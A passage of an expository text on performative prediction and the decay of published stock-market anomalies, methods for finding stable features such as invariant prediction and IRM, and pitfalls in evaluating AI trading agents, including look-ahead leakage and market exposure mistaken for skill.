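where y is the state of the economy, x stands for outside influences and e for chance. The coefficients b are what economists estimate from past data, and λ is the policy in force. Because people take the policy into account when they make decisions, b depends on λ. Estimates made under one policy may therefore give wrong answers about another. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but a government that deliberately raises inflation to create jobs may find that workers and companies come to expect it, and the relation breaks down. For an anomaly, λ would describe how many investors use the rule, and b would link a company's characteristic to its future return.

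Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning, treats the model itself as the thing people respond to. As before, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once somebody deploys it. Risk(θ, D) is the average error that settings θ make on data D. The 2023 paper *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* defines a stable point as settings θₛ that satisfy

θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ.

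At a stable point, the model is the best possible one for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives no reason to change it.

Suppose an analyst forecasts that an anomaly will earn θ basis points, clients trade on the forecast, and the average return is then 58 − aθ, where a measures how strongly their trading lowers the return. Each time the analyst retrains on the latest data, the new forecast is 58 minus a times the old one. With a = 0.5, the forecasts run 58, 29, 43.5, 36.3 and eventually settle at the stable point, 58/1.5, or about 38.7. With a = 1.5, they run 58, −29, 101.5 and keep swinging more widely.

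Kehrenberg and colleagues give the general condition for retraining to settle at a unique stable point:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared errors, γ and β are both 2, and ε in the example is a, so the condition is a < 1. If the response is stronger than that, or the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining may never settle. *Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper that introduced the theory, shows that when retraining settles under these conditions, the result is close to the best achievable.

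In general, though, a stable outcome is not necessarily the best one, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, citing earlier work. In the trading example, suppose the 58-point return drops by one point for every million dollars that investors commit. Competing investors keep adding money until they have committed $38 million and the return only covers the 20-point cost. This outcome is stable because nobody gains by adding or withdrawing money, but together the investors make no profit. One firm that controlled all the money would stop at $19 million, where it would clear 19 points, or $36,100 a month. That is the best outcome for investors, but it is not stable under competition because the 39-point return would attract others.

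There may also be no stable point. For example, a newsletter might recommend a strategy only after a profitable month. If it has enough subscribers to wipe out the profit whenever they follow it, neither "buy" nor "stay out" remains good advice once subscribers have taken it.

A developer can easily check for stability by collecting data under current conditions, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Passing shows only that the model in use suits the conditions it helped create. An anomaly that earns a steady 20 points with today's investors could earn more if they left and less if trading became cheaper, and the developer could not tell either from the current data.

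### Evidence for crowding

Investors speak of crowding when many of them hold the same positions. Each earns less as a result, and all of them can lose heavily if some have to sell at once. Because few investors disclose what they hold, researchers have tried to infer crowding from the shape of an anomaly's decline. Lee (2026), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, shows why this doesn't work. In a simple model, the remaining return is

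e = a/(N + 1),

where N is the number of competing traders and a is the size of the opportunity. With a = 116 and one trader, e is 58. Four more traders lower it to about 19, but so does a two-thirds fall in a with no new traders. Lee lists changes in risk, volatility, trading costs and the sample, as well as chance, as other ways to get the same curve.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lee fitted such a curve to the Sharpe ratios of well-known strategies and interpreted the shortfall below it as a sign of crowding. The revised version points out that comparing this signal with the same month's return can make it appear to predict crashes even when returns are random. If monthly returns are completely random and the worst tenth of months are called crashes, crashes are 1.61 times as likely in months when average performance over the latest 36 months, including the current one, is negative.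 This is because a crash lowers the average for the month in which it occurs. For crashes in the following month, the ratio is 1.

Adding the crowding signal slightly worsened Lee's forecasts of the next month's crashes for eight American strategies from 2015 to 2024. The average penalty for error was 0.4710 without the signal and 0.4734 with it, compared with 0.4715 from assuming the historical crash rate. Results for Europe, Japan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region depended on how Lee scored the forecasts and were too imprecise to rule out a useful signal. Overall, the results are evidence against this measure of crowding, but not against crowding itself.

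*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Chang Liu, 2026) looks instead at conditions at launch. It follows 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, of the kind that banks sell to pension funds and other large investors. Liu works for an asset manager that provided the data. Each strategy has a simulated record from before its launch, averaging 13.7 years, and a live record afterwards. With every strategy rescaled to the same volatility, the average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after.

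Liu then sorted the strategies by how well others of the same type had been doing just before launch, compared with their long-run average. Returns improved by about 0.8 percentage points for the fifth that launched in the weakest conditions, while returns for the two fifths that launched in the strongest conditions fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points. This fits the simple explanation that banks launch products after a good run, which then ends.

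Part of this pattern, however, comes from how Liu calculates the change. It is the live return minus the return in the year before launch, so a good year before launch automatically lowers it. In a regression that controlled for each strategy's own earlier return, type and launch year, prior conditions had no reliable relation to the overall decline. Another regression, which measured strategies against their peers, found a relation in the opposite direction from the one Liu describes. The comparison of fifths is therefore a useful description but weak evidence of a cause.

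Liu also tested for crowding by counting how many strategies of the same type launched in the same year, which ranged from 1 to 105. Strategies launched in years with more launches of their type did not have larger declines. The count does not measure how much money was in these products, and it omits investors who made the same trades without buying a bank's product. Still, the result does not support the idea that competition from similar launches caused the average shortfall.

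Trading records are better evidence than return curves. McLean and Pontiff found that short sellers moved towards the stocks that published anomalies predict will do poorly, as we would expect if investors were reacting to the strategies. Lee cites a study by Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke that used institutions' holdings and found evidence that crowding is not a general cause of momentum's extreme losses. Investors may well have reduced momentum's ordinary returns without causing its crashes.

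### Comparisons that separate the causes

The most direct comparison is between published and unpublished rules over the same dates. A change that affects the whole market should lower both, while a reaction to a paper should mainly lower the return on the published rule. The estimated effect of the reaction is

(published after − published before) − (unpublished after − unpublished before).

If a published rule falls from 58 to 25 points while a similar unpublished one falls from 58 to 40, the market change accounts for 18 points of the decline and the reaction for the other 15.

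Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann's mined strategies are a flawed unpublished comparison group because publication affects their returns too. Many involve the same themes as published strategies, such as investment and share issuance, so an investor who trades on a paper about asset growth also moves the prices of stocks that a mined ratio selects. Subtracting the mined strategies' decline from that of the published predictors therefore removes part of the publication effect. The mined strategies might also have contained more luck and suffered less reaction, which could add up to the same total decline. For both reasons, the effect of publication isn't necessarily about zero, even though the mined strategies kept almost the same share of their returns as the published predictors did.

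A better comparison group of unpublished strategies would hold different stocks from any published rule, have similar returns and trading costs, and come from a search of similar length. Few strategies are likely to meet all these conditions. Staggered publication dates help because each anomaly can serve as a comparison before its own paper appears. They help less after 2005, when most well-known anomalies were already in print.

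Another way to separate the two causes is to compare open and closed markets, since only some of the investors who read a paper can trade on it. If a reaction to the strategy caused the decline, returns should fall where short selling is easy and foreign money can enter, and hold up where these are restricted. For example, Jacobs and Müller found that returns fell further after publication in countries that allow short selling. But those countries also tend to have newer trading technology, so the comparison can still confuse a reaction to the strategy with a change in the market.

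Combining the comparisons would be more convincing. If a country lifts a ban on short selling, researchers can compare the returns of published and unpublished rules there before and after the change. Cheaper trading should affect both kinds of rule, but if investors are reacting to the research, returns should fall further for the published rules, and new short positions should appear in the stocks those rules would short. Researchers would need several such countries, because a single change of law could coincide with a recession or a momentum crash.

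### Agents among other agents

An AI agent can cause a reaction when many people use the same model, because their separate decisions then move together. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested this in an artificial asset market. Six language models each forecast the next price of an asset over 50 rounds, without seeing one another's forecasts. The price in each round was

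price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the asset's average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. The asset's fundamental value, the price that its dividends justify, is 3/0.05, or 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, it is 98, so a shared mistake very nearly comes true.

If one of the six agents raises its forecast by 60, the price rises by 9.5, but if all six are copies of one model and raise their forecasts together, it rises by 57. Agents that simply forecast the last price would then let the price return slowly to 60, because each round removes about 5% of the gap. Agents that expect a rise to continue can overcome this correction.

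Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets made up of six copies of the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three rounds. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble in every run. A fifth model produced one in 40% of runs, and the other ten never did. Google's Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced bubbles.

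Results from single-model markets did not predict what happened when the researchers mixed models. They put six different models in one market, though only two of the six had formed bubbles in single-model markets. Bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

In another test, one Gemini-3-Flash agent joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. It began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when prices went elsewhere. Its written explanations discussed what the other participants were likely to predict. It earned an average of 536 points a round for accuracy, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the market more volatile. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but it forecast more cautiously, earned 320 points and made the market somewhat less volatile.

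A developer who tested Gemini-3-Flash only among copies of itself would have seen a perfectly steady forecaster. The second market had the same asset and pricing formula, and only the other agents differed. Unlike a fixed rule such as momentum, Gemini-3-Flash changed its method, and each change altered the prices that the other agents then responded to.

The experiment has limits as a model of real markets. The agents earned points for accurate forecasts and never traded, and all 15 models are now old. The feedback also runs in the opposite direction from that of a published anomaly, because a forecast in this market tends to come true when many agents share it, whereas an anomaly tends to disappear as more investors trade on it. In Pénasse's account, however, this trading can temporarily raise an anomaly's returns in a real market before eroding them.

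Opponents who learn can react to an agent's strategy even if only one copy of the agent exists. A poker program that never bluffs may beat players who have not met it, then lose once they notice that it never bluffs. Tests against a fixed set of opponents would miss this because those opponents cannot adjust.

### When to expect no reaction

A strategy provokes a reaction only if somebody notices it or its effects, gains by responding, and can change the outcome. Otherwise, the data distribution D(θ) is the same whatever the model does, and any decline must come from luck or a changed environment. For example, a weather forecast may affect umbrella sales, but it does not affect the rain. In a market where investing a million dollars lowers the return by one basis point, an investor who puts $10,000 into a private rule lowers it by a hundredth of a basis point.

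Investors may also know about a strategy but have no reason to trade on it. An anomaly that earns 15 points but costs 20 to trade can survive for decades after publication, which may be why so much of the return in Chen and Welch's data came from small companies. Such an anomaly could still disappear if trading costs later fall.

Cochrane's argument that a fair reward for risk should persist is hard to apply. Investors who learn from a paper that certain stocks are riskier than they had thought should sell them, which should raise the stocks' expected return. But Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found that returns fell substantially for the 36 predictors that the original papers attributed to risk. The papers may have mistaken mispricing for risk, or the risks may have changed. Either way, an anomaly's returns may decline even if a researcher judges that it rewards risk.

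How to test an agent depends on its task. A maze's walls stay the same whichever route the agent takes, so a developer can test the agent on mazes prepared in advance. An agent that sets prices for a shop needs a test in which competitors and customers can respond to its prices, preferably with many copies of the agent running at once if many shops will use it.

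## Finding which features the strategy depends on

A strategy can stop making money because its feature never carried any information, as with Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann's portfolios based on ticker letters. A feature can also be informative until its link to the outcome changes. As American companies moved from factories towards research, figures on physical investment may have become a worse guide to a company's prospects. Or the feature may still be as informative as before, but competition has removed the profit from using it. Suppose companies with high cash profits tend to stay profitable, and investors used to underestimate this. Once enough investors learn the pattern and bid up the shares, high cash profits still predict a company's later profits but no longer predict its return.

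Of these, only the ticker letters were a false discovery. An analyst can partly check for competition by testing whether the characteristic still predicts company profits after it has stopped predicting returns. That is harder with momentum, which is calculated from share prices instead of company accounts.

### A reliable feature and a stronger one

Suppose a learner predicts whether a stock will rise or fall using two features, each of which points up or down. Feature A agrees with the outcome 70% of the time in every regime. Feature B agrees 85% of the time in training and 30% of the time later.

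A learner that maximizes training accuracy picks B, and its accuracy later drops from 85% to 30%, worse than chance. Combining the two features doesn't help. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 36% of training cases and B is right in 71% of those, so the most accurate rule in training is to always follow B.

Now suppose the training data come from two regimes, and B agrees 95% of the time in one and 75% in the other. B's average is still 85%, but B is now identifiable as the unstable feature because its agreement changes between regimes while A's stays at 70%. With 100 observations per regime, B's 20-point gap is about four standard errors. A 10-point gap would need roughly four times as many observations to be as clear.

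If B agrees 85% of the time in every training regime, the training data can't distinguish it from a feature that will always agree 85% of the time. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that even unlimited data cannot identify the stable features if the spurious ones relate to the outcome identically in all environments. The developer then needs either a reason to distrust B or data from a new environment, such as a foreign market.

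The example suggests an invariance principle: prefer features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. For as long as B keeps working, a learner that uses A is 15 points less accurate than one that uses B. If B's later rate can only be 85% or 30%, B is the better choice on average when the chance of 85% is above 73%. The feature must also be predictive, since one that agrees with the outcome 50% of the time everywhere is stable but useless.

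### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the principle into a statistical test. The test assumes that the way an outcome depends on all its direct causes should stay the same when other things change. In each environment, the researcher predicts the outcome from every possible set of features, including the empty set. If the fitted relation or the size of the errors differs between environments, the researcher rejects that set. The test then selects the features that appear in every set that was not rejected.

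In the example, the possible sets are no features, A alone, B alone, and both. Suppose A is a direct cause of the outcome and points up half the time in one regime and 90% of the time in the other. Stocks then rise 50% of the time in the first regime and 66% in the second, so the set with no features fails. Both sets that contain B fail because B's link to the outcome differs between regimes, so the only set that passes is A alone.

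If A had pointed up half the time in both regimes, stocks would have risen equally often in each, so the empty set would also have survived and the method would have returned nothing. It also returns nothing when there is only one environment. The method is cautious by design, so with tests at the 5% level, it has at most a 5% chance of including any feature that is not a true cause, but it may miss many that are. It is also slow, because each extra feature doubles the number of sets to test, and 20 features give more than a million.

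The guarantee requires the outcome to respond to its causes in the same way in every environment, though the environments may differ in other ways. The main version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome. Investors who trade on a published anomaly break the first assumption, because their trading changes how returns depend on the characteristic behind it. The test would then reject that characteristic even if it was genuine when researchers found it. Testing for invariance can therefore show that a link is unstable, but not whether the market changed or competition removed the return.

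A researcher with a single data set can create environments by splitting it, provided the outcome does not influence the variable used for the split. For example, the researcher could split momentum returns by whether the market had fallen over the previous two years, but not by whether the returns themselves were high that month. A random split would not help because the features would have the same relations to the outcome in both halves.

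### Learning the features as well

Testing sets of features does not suit images, in which a single pixel means little. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method, known as IRM, that learns the features too. A neural network Φ turns each input into a representation, and a classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

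minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier for Φ in every training environment.

If Φ keeps only A, the best classifier in both regimes assigns a 70% probability to a rise when A points up. If Φ keeps B, the best classifier assigns a 95% probability to B being right in one regime and 75% in the other, so no single classifier is best in both.

That condition is hard to impose on a neural network, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

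Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ × [slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1]² }

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's outputs, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A slope of zero means making the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the error in that environment. A model that treats B as 85% reliable, its average rate, is underconfident in the 95% regime and overconfident in the 75% regime, so it is penalized in both.

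Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. The model had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a perfect reader of shapes would score 75%. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. The table gives accuracy:

| | Training | Test with colour reversed |
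|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Plain training, which minimizes the error on all the training data pooled together, produced a model that relied mainly on colour. The IRM model came fairly close to one that was given no colour information.

The method needs the spurious link to vary across training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that it works for linear models when there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently, but did not prove this for neural networks. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that the practical version can fail even on very simple problems like those that motivated the method, and can do worse than plain training in new environments.

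### The record of specialized methods

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight specialized methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same tuning effort and trained 45,900 networks. No specialized method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

The result for coloured digits depended on how each method's settings were chosen. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%, averaged over the environments left out for testing. With settings chosen on data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. Settings that make a model ignore colour lower its accuracy in the training environments, so a developer who selects on that accuracy rejects them. But a developer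 preparing for an unknown future has no test data to select on.

Later comparisons have been similar, with exceptions. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They call the gains from specialized methods marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%, but it understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. Even there, a model trained directly on the new conditions reached 99.9%, so most of the gap remained. One method, MBCD, was among the best at recognizing actions in kitchens but did slightly worse than plain training on the motors.

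### Whether the benchmarks can detect spurious features

A tie between methods is informative only if relying on a spurious feature would have lowered the score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of their seven datasets, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. For example, a model might be trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. That test is hard, but it may not include any shortcut that stops working in the new environment.

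In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. On many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new ones. If those models were exploiting shortcuts that later failed, the opposite should often happen. They derived the conditions under which a test can reveal reliance on spurious features, and showed that this pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still had the pattern. The long run of ties is therefore good evidence that plain training copes with many kinds of change, but weak evidence that it avoids spurious features.

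Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays that relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A test at a second hospital might not reveal this reliance if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes. The model would do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

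Average scores can hide such cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models that were more accurate in the training environment did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search can find some groups by luck, as a search for anomalies can, but the examples in each group also shared recognizable content.

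Specialized methods can help much more when a benchmark contains spurious features. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy gains over plain training of 38.9% on Waterbirds, where a bird's background is misleading, and 49.5% on CelebA, a collection of faces, but only 6.6% on coloured digits. The method had an advantage over IRM because it also used a few unlabelled examples from the test environment. However, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a comparison across ten data sets in which methods using such examples often failed to improve on plain training.

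More varied training data may matter more than the choice of method. In Zhou and colleagues' version of the coloured digits, the link between colour and label was either the same in all training environments or differed strongly between them. These are the accuracies on the worst-scoring group:

| | Same link everywhere | Varied link |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 54% | 76% |
| IRM | 61% | 84% |

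Variation added 22 points to plain training, while switching to IRM added 7 or 8. The data in the first column had no variation to detect, so IRM's lead there must come from something else. Zhou and colleagues report similar improvements for Waterbirds and CelebA, but the "high diversity" data in those tests had no spurious bias, so the results mainly show that removing a bias helps.

The search can still be hard even with variation. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many observations as trying every combination of features. They also prove that in some cases no fast method can find the stable features, even though the data contain enough information to do so. The proof relies on a plausible but unproven assumption about hard computational problems.

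Models trained on much of the web raise another difficulty, because their training data may already cover the supposedly new environments (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). Broad training did not stop the models of the time from relying on spurious features. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best vision-language model scored 37.9% on questions designed around such features. Those models are now old, so the score is not a guide to current ones.

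### Removing and shuffling a feature

A developer can also remove a feature from a trained model's input and measure how much the model's performance changes. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies this test to reward models that score an AI system's answers about images. Removing the images at test time revealed shortcuts that used only the text. These shortcuts were accurate on data like the training data but much less accurate elsewhere. A developer could similarly delete the news headlines from a trading agent's input and see whether its trades change.

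Removing a feature and retraining can show whether a model relies on that feature, but not whether the feature will help in a later regime. In the two-feature example, removing B lowers training accuracy from 85% to 70%, which makes B look valuable. In the later regime, the same change raises accuracy from 30% to 70%. Correlated features can also hide a model's reliance on B. If the data include a near copy of B, the retrained model will use the copy, and its accuracy will hardly change.

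An analyst studying an anomaly already knows which characteristic the rule uses, but that characteristic may be a proxy for another. For example, growth in book value was probably a proxy for share issuance.

Shuffling keeps the feature but reassigns its values at random among the cases. Permutation importance is the resulting increase in error. If a model always follows B and the market rises half the time, shuffling B lowers its training accuracy from 85% to 50%. Shuffling A doesn't change the accuracy, so A gets an importance of zero even though it is the only reliable feature.

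When features are correlated, shuffling can make a useful feature look unimportant. *Predictability of Machine Learning Algorithms and Related Feature Extraction Techniques* (2023) gives the example of predicting rain from the 8 a.m. temperature. That temperature may look important until somebody adds the 9 a.m. temperature, which carries nearly the same information.

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that a useless feature can also appear important if it is correlated with other features, and that adding test data does not correct this error if the training set stays the same.

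Shuffling a feature can give misleading results because it creates impossible cases. If an analyst shuffles company size but leaves trading volume alone, some of the largest companies will appear to have almost no trading in their shares. A flexible model was not trained on any such companies, so its predictions for them may be wildly wrong. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found in simulations that shuffling gave accurate results for linear models but could be very misleading for neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees).

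Analysts can reduce the problem by adjusting for the other features, for example by shuffling only among similar companies. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) finds such adjustments usable when correlations are low to moderate, but warns that the results can mislead when correlations are stronger. It suggests grouping correlated features and treating each group as one feature. This shows whether the model depends on the group, but not which features within it matter.

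### Reversing a correlation and retraining

Reversing a feature's correlation with the outcome is a harsher test than removing the feature, because a model that relies on it will make systematic errors. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* describes a simulation in which colour matched the label between 50% and 98% of the time in training, and the test reversed the relation. At 98%, a model trained in the standard way was almost 99% accurate on the training data and 14% accurate on the reversed test. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both at every level of agreement between colour and label.

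A strategy can fail when a correlation it depends on disappears, even if the correlation doesn't reverse. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained models to detect buses and trucks in images where colour was linked to the type of vehicle. Strengthening that link from 0.75 to 0.9 raised measured accuracy for trucks by 4.2%, but lowered it by 21% on a test set without the link.

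Reversal requires the developer to suspect the right feature and to be able to change it alone. The colour of a digit is easy to change alone, but a stock's past return is tied to its price, its market value and every ratio that contains them, so reversing only the return produces another set of impossible companies. If the developer reverses all of these together, they cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which one the model relied on. A complete reversal may also be more extreme than any change the strategy will face in practice. It would cut the accuracy of a model that follows B to 15%, but if B never agrees with the label less than 75% of the time in practice, that model will still beat one that follows A.

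Before adding environments, a developer can check how much the existing ones vary. Zhou and colleagues suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the outcome in every environment and subtracting the lowest from the highest. If rises and falls are equally common, feature A's correlation is 0.4 in both training regimes, a range of zero, while feature B's is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other, a range of 0.4.

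This check can make a stable feature look unstable. If A points up 90% of the time in the second regime, as in the earlier example, its correlation there drops to about 0.25, even though a stock is as likely as before to rise when A points up. So the developer should also compare how often the outcome occurs for each value of the feature.

If the environments are too similar, the remedy is to retrain in more varied ones, but the type of variation matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) started with coloured digits in three environments, two with a positive link between colour and label and one with a strongly negative link. Models did badly in the negative environment when it was left out of training. Performance in the worst environment stayed far below the typical level after an environment with a weaker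 positive link was added, but adding one with a negative link closed most of the gap.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds this kind of variation into training sets for text classification by changing the strength of the spurious correlations. New environments help less if correlated features keep moving together, because the new data still give no way to tell which of them matters. The developer of the coin-game agent can build levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, but market researchers have to find a period or a country in which two characteristics did not move together.

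## Checking the record of AI trading agents

Some AI agents now trade stocks, so the checks developed for anomalies can be applied directly to agents. In the usual design, a program gathers prices and news at set times, puts them into a prompt for a language model, and sends the model's orders to a broker or a simulator. Builders often report that such agents beat the market in tests on past data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, put six language models through 91 simulated runs in three periods of the American market and found no reliable sign of skill at picking stocks. ("Beta" is the investor's word for market exposure.)

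### Four ways a good record can mislead

A simulation can show an agent news before it was published. Many simulations match headlines to prices by date. If a company reports good results at 16:05, the simulation attaches the headline to that day's 16:00 closing price, and the agent can buy at a price set before the results were public.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on data from 2026. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised outlook, and shorts it after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when news was matched by date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 6.7 when each headline was replayed at its publication time and trades started at the next opening price. The difference came from trades on 178 headlines that appeared after the close, which earned 103.0 basis points per trade in the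 first version and lost 8.3 in the second. The remaining trades must have lost about 16 basis points on average even in the first version.

These two versions differ in the trade price as well as the timing of the news. In a separate experiment, Wang let agents see the evening's headlines early but made them trade at the next morning's price. Over five days, their decisions beat the S&P 500 by 0.02%, while those of agents with correctly timed news trailed it by 0.04%, a negligible difference. This kind of look-ahead improves returns mainly when the simulation also lets the agent trade at the old price.

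Correct timestamps don't help if the model's training data cover the test period. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 a random one. For windows after its training data end, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

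Market exposure can also be mistaken for skill. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 1.4% in 2022 while the S&P 500 lost 18.6%, which would put it at the top of a ranking for that year. But it made only four trades all year and had a market slope of 0.01, so it had hardly invested. The list of stocks an agent chooses from can also make it look skilled. Wang's agents chose among 56 companies that are among the largest today, a list nobody could have drawn up at the start of 2020. Holding all 56 equally in 2020 would have returned 40.1%, against 17.2% for the index.

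Finally, a good record may be a single lucky run. Language models vary their answers, so the same agent can trade differently on the same days. Two runs of one model that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst of the six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A builder who runs an agent several times and publishes the best result partly selects for luck, and nobody can correct for this without a log of the trials.

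### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang's benchmark covers the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and a rising market from January to November 2026. Each agent started with $100,000 and made decisions after every fifth market close. It could hold up to ten stocks but could not short any, and it paid trading costs. These are the average returns when the agents did not know which companies they were trading, with three simple alternatives for comparison:

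| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| All 56 stocks equally | 40.1% | −12.4% | 11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |

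All six models did better than the index in 2022 and worse in 2026, mainly because they kept about half their money in cash. They also moved in and out of stocks at bad times. On average, stocks made up 69% of the agents' portfolios at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Wang split each run's returns into alpha and exposure to the market, small companies, growth stocks and momentum. No run had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. But a single run lasts only about a year, and its alpha typically has a standard error of 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% would count as significant. Momentum's alpha in Jegadeesh and Titman's sample was about 12% a year, so even an agent that good would probably not have had a significant alpha. Averaging all 91 runs gives a more precise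 estimate of −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which nearly rules out skill in the average agent.

In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return when gains and losses are both counted as positive amounts, so the figure is not exposure's share of the profit. For example, if market exposure adds 6 points, growth exposure subtracts 1 and alpha subtracts 2, the agent gains 3 points, and exposure accounts for 7 of the 9 points of movement, or 78%.

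The simulator could undermine all of this if it leaked future information, so Wang also built a check for look-ahead. It feeds an agent's recorded orders through copies of the market in which random values replace every price and headline after a chosen day. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information has leaked from the future. Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks. It caught all of them when the chosen days were days on which the agent made decisions. It caught only 36 when the chosen days were at fixed points in each period, because a leak that lasts a single evening shows up only on a decision day.

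### Comparing decisions with random choices

An agent has only one annual return each year but may make a hundred or more trades, and each trade can be compared with what luck would have produced. Wang replaced the stock in every purchase and sale with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. If an agent buys a software stock just before software stocks rise, most of the random replacements rise too, so the agent gets no credit for the sector's gain.

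An agent without skill should land at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average. The 91 runs averaged 54. Chance would typically move that average by about 3 points if the runs were independent, and probably by more here, because many runs shared a model and all shared the same three markets. Seven runs landed above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected in each group by chance. The method does not measure skill at choosing sectors or timing investments. When Wang replaced whole portfolios with random stocks from any sector, the average percentile was 55, so choosing sectors added little.

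The agents' sales did slightly more harm than good. Over the next five trading days, the stocks they sold beat the index by 0.32% (t = 2.2). After 20 days, the stocks they bought had beaten the index by 1.01% and the stocks they sold by 0.94%. Both groups probably did well because the list contains companies that stayed large, so comparing only the purchases with the index would have made the agents look skilful.

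### What the agents gained from the news

Wang also recovered the exact prompt behind each decision and examined which features predicted a purchase. The five models that traded regularly all favoured stocks with positive news. But the news score in the prompt carried almost no information by the time the agents could trade on it. Its rank correlation with the stock's return relative to the index over the next five days was 0.004.

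Two tests with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash correspond to removing and shuffling a feature. The agents received no headlines in the first test and real headlines about the wrong companies in the second. Compared with matching runs that had the correct news, total returns were 0.3 percentage points lower without headlines and 2.2 points lower with the wrong ones. The average five-day result per decision was slightly better in both tests. All these differences could be due to chance.

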